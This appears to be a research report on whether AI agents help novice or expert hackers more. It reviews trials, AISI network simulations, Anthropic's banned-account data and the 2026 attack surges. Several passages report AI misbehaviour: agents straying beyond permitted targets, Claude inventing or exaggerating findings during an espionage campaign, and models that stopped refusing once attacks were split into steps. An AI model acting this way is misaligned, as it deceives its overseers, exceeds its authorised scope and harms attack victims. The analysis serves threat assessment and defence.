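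Over 101 attempts, novices with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, a random novice with the code had an estimated 59 per cent chance of outdoing a random novice without it (interval 46 to 72 per cent). That interval includes 50 per cent, which would mean the code made no difference, so the second analysis does not rule out that possibility.

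Among people who completed tasks under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of that may be luck, since people who do badly on one attempt often do better on the next. Even if the whole gain is real, it narrowed the skill gap among novices, and there were no experts to compare them with.

Che and colleagues also tested ten models and found that they rarely refused a request when it was split into harmless-looking steps and made one step at a time, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. RAND's participants got refusals much more often. A likely reason is that Che and colleagues had already split the attacks into steps, which a beginner may not know how to do.

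### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's researchers later ran their challenges again with Claude Code, a coding agent that anyone can install, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

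If a novice and a technical user both handed these challenges to the agent and got the same result, their difference in skill would no longer affect how well they did. The novice would gain more on the easiest chain, where novices presumably started lower. Both would gain about the same on the harder chains, because almost nobody in either group could finish those without the agent.

The follow-up used newer models, though, and also let them act as agents. Nobody knows how RAND's participants would have done with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the AI do the work.

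Despite the study's title, no novices took part. The users were researchers who knew that every challenge had a solution and could tell when a process had hung. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, but expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

Nobody was defending the targets either. A real company may notice an intruder and shut them out, and its defenders may have AI of their own. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, because agents now do so well against passive systems that tests without defenders may soon stop being informative. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems (those missing available security fixes) or will be able to very soon.

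One model also used progress that a different model had left on a system, which saved it time and money. An unskilled offender might benefit in the same way from a more skilled attacker's break-in, if the victim has not fully cleaned up.

### One competition, two winners

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, published results in March 2026 from a three-day competition with 36 challenges. The company compared 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that about 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human teams.

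| AI teams compared with human teams | All teams, or weaker teams where stated | Top teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges solved | 3.2 times as high | 1.69 times as high |
| Speed | 12.5 per cent slower (weaker teams) | About 4 times as fast |
| Output in the time allowed | 1.4 times as much | Up to 4.1 times as much |

Weaker teams gained more from AI in the share of challenges they solved, but only the top teams clearly got faster, while weaker ones often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box announced that AI "levels the playing field". IT Brief New Zealand covered the same data under nearly the opposite headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

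Even the solve rates may show a larger absolute gain for the top teams. Hack The Box reports that top teams solved 27 per cent of challenges with AI and 16 per cent without, which matches their ratio of 1.69 and is a difference of 11 percentage points. A ratio of 3.2 would add as many points only if the average human team solved at least 5 per cent of the challenges. More than half of the human teams solved none, so the average may well have been lower.

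The AI advantage was largest, at 3.89 times, on medium-difficulty challenges. It shrank on the hardest ones, three of which no AI team completed. The customer-support tool also saved the most time on moderately uncommon problems.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than a trial because teams chose whether to use AI. An AI team's rank also reflects both its members' skill and the quality of the agent they built, so a top AI team may have had ordinary hackers and an excellent agent. If Hack The Box took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, the elite AI figures come from only six teams. The best human team beat the best AI team, but this is less impressive given that there were eight times as many human teams. Hack The Box concludes that companies should train people to direct AI, and it sells such training.

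### Experienced testers with an agent

A randomised trial provides better evidence on skilled people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, or breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, which had a few systems facing the internet and the rest behind a firewall. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

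| Result | Testers without AI | Testers with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 27 on average | 66 on average | 76 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent nearly tripled the number of weaknesses that experienced testers found. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the agent found more weaknesses and scored higher. Model use cost about $7.50 per participant, or about 5 per cent of their roughly $150 fee.

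The agent alone did better on number and severity than the average tester who used it. Someone with no skill who typed in the goal and went away might therefore have matched an experienced tester with the same agent. The testers do seem to have helped in getting further inside, since most of those with the agent reached the internal network and the agent alone did not. But the agent alone had only one try, and 7 of the 20 testers with the agent failed too. With the same chance of success as theirs, it would fail about one time in three.

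The records of what people did somewhat strengthen the case for human help. Yu and colleagues logged 1,131 interventions, and in nearly half of them the tester told the agent what to do next. When it ran by itself, the agent kept working on a system that gave no further access. One tester redirected it to another system, from which it got into the internal network. Another tester recognized from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to find out why.

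Some useful interventions required little expertise. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester told it to keep exploring, as a persistent novice could have done, and the agent eventually got in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

The highest score in the trial, 158, went to a tester without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. Testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the agent found, and 11 of these were in the two most serious categories. The agent made attacks more alike. Of the 13 testers who used it to reach the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. If offenders using the same agent behave similarly, a defender could stop many of them by closing one gap, and experts who look for other ways in would keep an advantage.

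The trial shows that skilled people can gain a great deal from an agent, but because every participant had experience, it doesn't show whether novices would gain more or less.

### Attacks without a human operator

AISI has built a series of simulated networks to test how far agents get without human help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. One is a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to do it. The other is an industrial control system that takes seven steps. AISI later added Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security.

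| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company, 32 steps | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average |
| Company, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 steps on average |
| Company, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Company, 32 steps | Later version of Mythos Preview | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
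| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Completed in all 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Completed in all 12 runs |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models substantially exceeded that pace.

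Money can replace some of the operator's skill. In the earlier tests, AISI found that letting a model read and write ten times as much text, at roughly ten times the cost, improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. The operator needed no particular technical knowledge to do this. Both a rich novice and a gang can therefore buy better results.

The first company network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy, a later network, follows many recommended security practices, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network's builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to build. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2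 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal", which requires almost no expertise from the user.

At $168 a run, the model would be a minor expense for most offenders. Murray and colleagues assumed that a ransomware gang makes 200 attempts a year, which would cost about $34,000 at this price. Their figures imply that the gang collects $2.1 million. An amateur with $1,000 could afford five runs, and a syndicate with $1 million could afford nearly 6,000. The amateur gains an ability they lacked before, but the syndicate can use it more than a thousand times as often.

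The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI also tested the model with its safeguards off, which members of the public cannot do, although developers may let some verified users do more through trusted access.

Open-weight models may remove that last obstacle. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the lag stays the same, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027.

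### What the expert still adds

None of these studies had novices and experts use the same agent to attack a defended network. Such a trial would be the most direct test of whether skill still matters when the agent does the work. Without one, the best way to judge is to look at the parts of a crime that the tests leave out or that agents still do badly.

Choosing the victim is one of them, because in every test the organisers had already picked the target. An offender has to find, among many thousands of companies, one with money, weak defences and a reason to pay, and that choice largely determines L, the loss from a successful attack. Experienced criminals have an advantage here because they have seen which victims pay. That advantage may not last, since an agent can do some of this research, just as Heiding and colleagues' system researched people before writing to them.

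Attackers also need skill to stay hidden, which neither RAND's follow-up nor AISI's Zero Energy runs tested properly, because nobody was watching for intruders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow tasks at least once. The tasks covered evasion, network attacks and software flaws, so agents may already have some of this skill, but succeeding once at a narrow task is easier than going unnoticed throughout a real attack. On real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 39 per cent of hard ones and none in the most difficult category.

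An invented example shows how much evasion can matter. Suppose an attack takes 15 hours and a novice's agent has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered in each hour. The attack will go undetected about 21 per cent of the time. If an expert who knows what sets off alarms can halve the hourly risk, that rises to 46 per cent. If a better agent finishes in five hours, the figures are 59 per cent for the novice and 77 per cent for the expert. Faster agents would therefore reduce the advantage an expert gains from caution, at least for attacks that can end quickly.

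Experts may also be better at keeping an agent under control. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with the agent made 505 attempts to reach targets outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by testers without it. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that goes beyond its intended targets gives defenders more chances to notice it. It may also break into a hospital or government agency that the offender would have avoided for fear of the police response.

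The tests stop before the offender has to turn access into money. A novice may not know whether there is anything to sell. Yu and colleagues' reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings that testers with the agent reported, some because the evidence did not support them. In one case the AI described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. An experienced tester can check such a report, but a novice who relied on it to extort a company would have nothing to back up the threat.

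## 832 accounts banned by Anthropic for cyber misuse

AI companies have records of what offenders ask their models to do, including those who never post on a forum or volunteer for a trial. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used Anthropic's records to study 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious hacking.

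Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators detected the accounts, and the researchers then kept only those with enough detail to show which hacking methods the user wanted help with. The 832 are therefore not a random sample of offenders, or even of banned accounts.

### How Anthropic sorted and scored the accounts

The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and the techniques they use to reach them. This produced 13,873 recorded actions covering 482 techniques. The average of 16.7 actions per account is very close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so the count seems to show which techniques an account used, not how often it used them. Someone who attacked one company would look the same as someone who attacked thirty in the same way. The data are therefore much better evidence of what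 AI helps people do than of how far it increases the amount they do.

Claude mostly helped with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 per cent) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers in a network the attacker has already entered. Perhaps few of the others got into a network, or they moved through it without help, or Claude refused to help. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

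Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's profile | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, links to known threats |
| The model's contribution | 0–35 | A model able to help with the harm, and an interface that can automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

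Risk formulas usually multiply their components, because an attack fails if any one is missing. Guru and colleagues instead add the scores for the user's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so that a zero on one doesn't hide the others. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a working computer worm. If that user scored 0 for profile, 30 for the model's contribution and 15 for impact, multiplying would give 0, while adding gives 45.

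An additive score makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it measures concern rather than damage. Malware that nobody has used can still score high. The score also compresses differences between offenders, because the maximum is only about twice the average of 46.8, however much more damage the most dangerous user does.

### What a weak correlation with skill means

To find out whether skilled users were riskier, Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the score and compared skill with what remained. More skilled accounts tended to score higher on the rest, but the correlation was only 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared).

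The range of methods also differed little by skill level. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users got help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who got the most uplift were not necessarily the most skilled. A weak correlation means that some low-skilled users scored high, but it cannot show who gained most, because every account in the data had AI and nobody knows what its user would have scored without it. Suppose experts score 5 points more than novices when both have AI. If the gap would have been 30 points without AI, novices gained 25 points more than experts. If it would have been only 2 points, because novices could have used ready-made tools, experts gained 3 points more, but the correlation would be the same.

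Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecoms company's annual report on data breaches, analysed an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts. For each technique that users sought help with, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the recorded techniques had one or none. Much of what novices did with Claude was therefore possible without it, at least for someone who could find the right tool and get it to work. Novices may benefit most from Claude's help with those two steps.

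Errors in the skill grades could also weaken the correlation. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it may have underrated experts who typed careless requests and overrated beginners who pasted in an expert's instructions. If real differences accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the skill grades and 80 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score, the true correlation would be 0.28 / √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.40.

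The way Anthropic found these accounts could have a similar effect. If it mostly notices users who are either skilled or alarming in some other way, the unskilled users in the data will mostly be the alarming ones, while skilled users will be included either way. That would make skill look less important than it is. The most careful experts may be missing entirely, because they disguise their requests or run open-weight models on their own machines.

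### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Most of the change was probably from low to medium, since Verizon reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 accounts in its version of the data were high or critical.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and it could even explain all of it. In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk users in each half of the year, and Anthropic always catches 20 per cent of the low-risk ones. If it caught 10 per cent of the medium-risk users in the first half and about 25 per cent in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33 to 56 per cent with no change in what offenders were doing.

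The score could also have risen because more people switched from the chatbot to Claude Code. Using tools that can automate actions adds points, and four fifths of the accounts in the study used Claude Code.

Changes in what users asked for are somewhat better evidence of a real shift. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more common, while phishing became 8.6 per cent less common. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and medium-skill users getting help during live break-ins, which had been typical of a small high-risk group. That would be a capability uplift. It is weak evidence about the entry effect, because a selected set of banned accounts cannot show whether the number of offenders grew.

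Phishing made up 44 per cent of the break-in methods that users sought help with, yet Verizon found that phishing's share of actual breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without making their attacks on organisations succeed more often. Its data exclude fraud against individuals, where better English may help more.

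### A state espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

One user in the study received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this user's activity, detected in mid-September 2025, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It used 30 techniques, fewer than some accounts that Anthropic rated low risk. It stood out because an agent linked the techniques together and carried them out.

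People chose the targets and approved each major step, and the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, testing it and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The group could probably have run the same campaign without AI, given enough staff, so the main gain was in labour. The group was well funded and professionally organised, and relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the work would have taken about ten people.

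Klein also said that the hardest part was building the software that directed the agent, and that humans had to do it. Groups that run many operations benefit most from that work. Suppose a campaign takes one person ten months by hand, or one month with software that takes 15 months to build. The software would add six months to the first campaign, but over ten campaigns it would save 75 of 100 months. These groups' advantage may already be shrinking, because two of the groups Anthropic investigated in 2026 used attack software that anyone can download.

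Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". If that means five, the success rate was about 17 per cent. That isn't obviously poor, since Murray and colleagues assumed 6.4 per cent for ransomware gangs, although those gangs attack different victims. Without a comparable campaign by human spies, the failures cannot show whether AI made the group more or less successful.

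The agent's mistakes are better evidence about the role of skill. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. People therefore had to check its results, which is much easier for professional hackers than for novices.

Several outsiders questioned Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no technical traces that others could use to check it, and that all the techniques were off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done, a distinction that matters for judging uplift. The estimate of ten people comes from the company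 whose product did the work, and it could be biased in either direction, since a company may want its model to look powerful but not dangerous.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something private. She suspected they wanted attention. One simpler explanation is that Claude is better than the alternatives. But if other state groups use only private systems, Anthropic's data will miss much of what experts gain from AI.

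### A ransomware seller who apparently could not write ransomware

At about the same time, a much less skilled offender in Britain was selling ransomware made with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) traces the seller's activity on criminal forums to at least January 2025. Prices ranged from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from security software. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write the encryption or fix faults without AI, and that North Korea's remote workers similarly could not do their jobs without it.

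Without AI, the seller would probably have had no ransomware of their own to sell. They could still have rented it from an established operator, as many offenders do, or resold someone else's. AI therefore greatly increased the seller's abilities, by letting a likely customer become a supplier, but it did not turn an honest person into a criminal.

Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from how they used Claude, which doesn't show what they could do alone. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. People may rely on Claude this heavily because they can't do the work themselves or because they would rather not.

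Anthropic examined the ransomware and judged it capable, but gave no figures for sales or victims. The seller would need to sell about 190 complete kits a year, at $800 each, to match the $150,000 that Murray and colleagues expect a member of a ransomware gang to earn. The harm also depends on the buyers, who still have to break into companies and collect the money.

This case appears to conflict with the research of Hughes and colleagues, who found no credible account on criminal forums up to December 2025 of AI making malware meaningfully better. The two findings may be compatible, because sellers have good reason not to tell customers that a chatbot wrote the product. Forum research may therefore miss some of the novices AI has helped most.

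| | Espionage campaign | Ransomware seller |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without AI | Professional group with state backing | Apparently unable to write ransomware |
| What Claude did | Carried out most of the operation | Wrote and repaired the product |
| Likely alternative without AI | The same work with about ten people | Renting or reselling other people's ransomware |
| Main gain | More work from each operator | A new ability |
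| Known result | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Products on sale, with sales and victims unknown |

The seller gained more than the spies did, relative to what each could do before. The spies probably did more harm, since they got into major technology companies and government agencies, but there is no estimate of the damage in either case.

### One person doing the work of a team

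Other cases are harder to classify because one person of unknown skill did a great deal. In summer 2025, Anthropic found a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month. A ten-member ransomware gang succeeds about 13 times a year, by Murray and colleagues' figures. The comparison is rough because this criminal stole data without locking it, and Anthropic reported the ransoms demanded, not those paid. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience.

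Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and says that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they show what some people can do with AI rather than what most offenders achieve.

The best example for Anthropic's claim is a French-speaking activist who worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including organisations linked to European political parties. The activist stole donor and member records and built a search engine to look people up by name. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat. But the activist had also built a program to find accidentally exposed access keys and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented software flaw. Whether those are a novice's achievements depends on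 how much of the method came from Claude.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, fit the claim better in one respect. Anthropic says they often did not understand the systems they broke into and left the details to AI. One went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But they already had ways to extort victims and sell what they stole, which most novices lack.

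Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated projects found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. People like these may gain more from AI than unskilled or expert attackers do, because they know enough to direct an agent and check its work but do not yet have an expert's experience or a large team.

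AI also removed a delay for experienced spies. A group whose methods resembled those of Russian state hackers set up agents to check whether security software had detected its malware, and to modify the malware until the software no longer detected it. Defenders could previously slow such groups down by publishing a new way to detect their tools.

People still made the most important decisions in all these operations, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic concludes that AI mainly lowers the cost of an attack (c in the offender's inequality) and leaves the possible payoff (L) largely unchanged, which makes less valuable victims worth attacking.

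Some offenders used stolen access keys to get AI without paying for it. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates used their victims' keys to attack other organisations. This activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners, so the number of misused accounts is an unreliable guide to the number of offenders.

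## The AI-assisted attacks of 2026

Anthropic's records show what some offenders did with Claude, but not whether AI was bringing new people into hacking or making existing offenders more active. That question became more urgent in autumn 2026, when attacks rose sharply in Britain and East Asia.

Knowing whether new or existing offenders caused the rise would only partly answer who gains more from AI, because how long someone has been an offender doesn't reliably show how skilled they are. A programmer who turns to crime after losing a job is a skilled newcomer, while some people have hacked for years without learning much.

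### One unskilled intruder and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to Amazon's security investigators in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026), the intruder had low to medium technical skill and probably wanted money. The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check, and the break-ins didn't rely on any flaw in the software.

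The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks, write most of the software and draft reports on the results. AWS judged that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team. However, the programs were clumsy and failed in unusual situations.

In several organisations the intruder then stole the complete database of staff passwords and also tried to get into backup systems, as ransomware gangs often do before they lock a victim's data. AWS reports no ransom demands, so nobody knows whether the campaign made any money.

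The intruder mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. AI produced accurate instructions, but the intruder couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. The intruder's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed security fixes or closed off access. The notes describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When a target proved difficult, the intruder moved on to an easier one.

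In the offender's inequality, AI probably did more here to raise n, the number of attempts, than to raise q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. One might have expected it to help a novice mainly by raising q. If one firewall in 200 had an easily guessed password, finding 600 of them would take 120,000 attempts, which is impractical by hand but easy for a program. Against a well-defended company, q seems to have stayed close to zero.

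Some of this would have been possible without AI. Criminals were using software to guess passwords long before chatbots, and this intruder also relied on free hacking tools. AWS thinks the same operation would once have required a much larger and more skilled team, but it has no record of what this person could do before and doesn't report whether they were new to crime. If they were already a criminal, the case is an output effect, even though they were unskilled.

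AWS could describe the campaign in such detail because the intruder had left attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Skilled groups seldom make that mistake, so published cases like this one will tend to feature careless people and are a poor guide to how common unskilled attackers are.

### Britain's warning in November

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers were using agent software intended for authorised security testing, and running it on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said these agents were faster and more thorough than human attackers, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run.

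The NCSC also said that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, yet credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the typical attacker could already carry out each step and now does it faster and more often, which would mostly be an increase in output. But the same software might well give a new ability to people who could never have carried out those steps, and they are not typical attackers. The NCSC's statement supports the view that existing offenders are doing more, but it doesn't rule out a large number of newcomers.

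The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using the most prominent of these tools, and an attacker reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October. Investigators can therefore infer little about an intruder's skill from finding the tool on a victim's network.

The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. This biases any count of AI-assisted attacks towards people who run the software without modifying it, because an expert who makes an agent quieter may not appear in the count.

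Three weeks before this warning, the NCSC had seemed less sure that attacks were rising. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials said AI was helping software companies find and fix far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The two statements are compatible, since the NCSC found that the attackers in its later warning were exploiting already well-known weaknesses.

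Finding and exploiting new flaws has usually been work for experts, so if AI were mainly making experts more capable, one might expect more attacks that use new flaws. A rise in familiar attacks fits better with novices who can now carry them out, or with experts who have chosen to carry out more of them. However, victims may take months to notice an attack that uses a new flaw, so a rise in such attacks could already have begun.

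Familiar methods do not by themselves show that an attacker is inexperienced. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) covers the year to 31 August 2026, just before the rise. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four common ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a real user's account. Even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix.

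Existing groups clearly dominated one category of victim before the autumn. Computer Weekly reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water. A large influx of amateurs could have made little difference to this category unless they chose quite different targets from those amateurs usually attack.

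### Japan's breach reports

Japan has better figures for the autumn, because companies there report leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access, excluding financial and telecoms companies. The April to August figure below is the total minus September and October.

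| Period | Incidents reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies reported fewer than 200 incidents a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). In early October the daily rate was about five times September's and eight times the average for April to August. The paper links many of the attacks after the spring to AI tools.

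Some of the October incidents may have begun earlier, since a company can take weeks to discover a break-in, and news of leaks elsewhere may have prompted more companies to look. A break-in at one supplier can also lead to reports from many of its customers. These effects could explain part of the jump, but probably not a fivefold increase within a month. AI's share of the increase is less certain, because the regulator counted all unauthorised access, whatever tools the intruder used.

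The number of incidents doesn't establish how many offenders there were. Murray and colleagues' figures imply that a ransomware gang succeeds about 13 times a year. At that rate, 830 successful attacks in 16 days would take nearly 1,500 gangs. The intruder in Amazon's case got into about 15 firewalls a day, a rate at which three or four people could reach 830 in 16 days. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a ransomware attack involves much more work than a break-in, and breaking into a firewall doesn't necessarily expose anyone's data. But the range is so wide that a steep rise in incidents can't be taken as evidence of a steep rise in offenders.

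One explanation for Japan's troubles is that AI has helped existing hacking groups abroad. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reports that the Japanese language used to hinder foreign hackers and that AI has largely removed this obstacle. AI translation also helps foreign beginners, but a gang that already knows how to break in, extort and launder money may have lacked only the language. At least one international group, Qilin, had taken an interest in Japan, ranking its computer security among the weakest in the world, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. That ranking doesn't show that Qilin carried out the October attacks.

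*Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reports a similar wave of attacks in South Korea in the same weeks. This fits the language explanation, since Korean would have offered much the same protection. But attacks also rose in Britain, where English had never kept foreign hackers out, so better translation cannot be the only cause.

The leaks varied widely in size. Between April and mid-October, they exposed the data of about 260 million people, counting some of them more than once. Six incidents, 0.3 per cent of the total, exposed more than 10 million people each and together accounted for at least 23 per cent of the people affected. An automated search for weak passwords can find a big company as easily as a small one, so the largest leaks were not necessarily the work of experts.

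The thieves' earnings may have risen much less than the number of break-ins, because the price of Japanese personal data probably falls when many people try to sell it at once.

### What the NCSC expected each group to gain

In January 2024, well before these attacks, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted how much uplift AI would give three types of attacker over the next two years. Its four grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so plain "uplift" is the second-highest.

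| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
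| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The less-skilled group has higher grades than organised crime in three of the five stages and a lower one only for moving through a network, which is skill-levelling in the proportional sense. The NCSC did not expect novices to catch up, because it judged that the most capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. The grades do not account for the size of each group or how much damage it does, so they cannot be used to forecast total harm.

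The assessment is not entirely consistent about malware. The text says that gains in writing malware and moving through networks would very likely go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table shows a larger gain in tools for novices than for organised criminals. The NCSC may have meant that novices would improve from a very low starting point without becoming good enough to matter.

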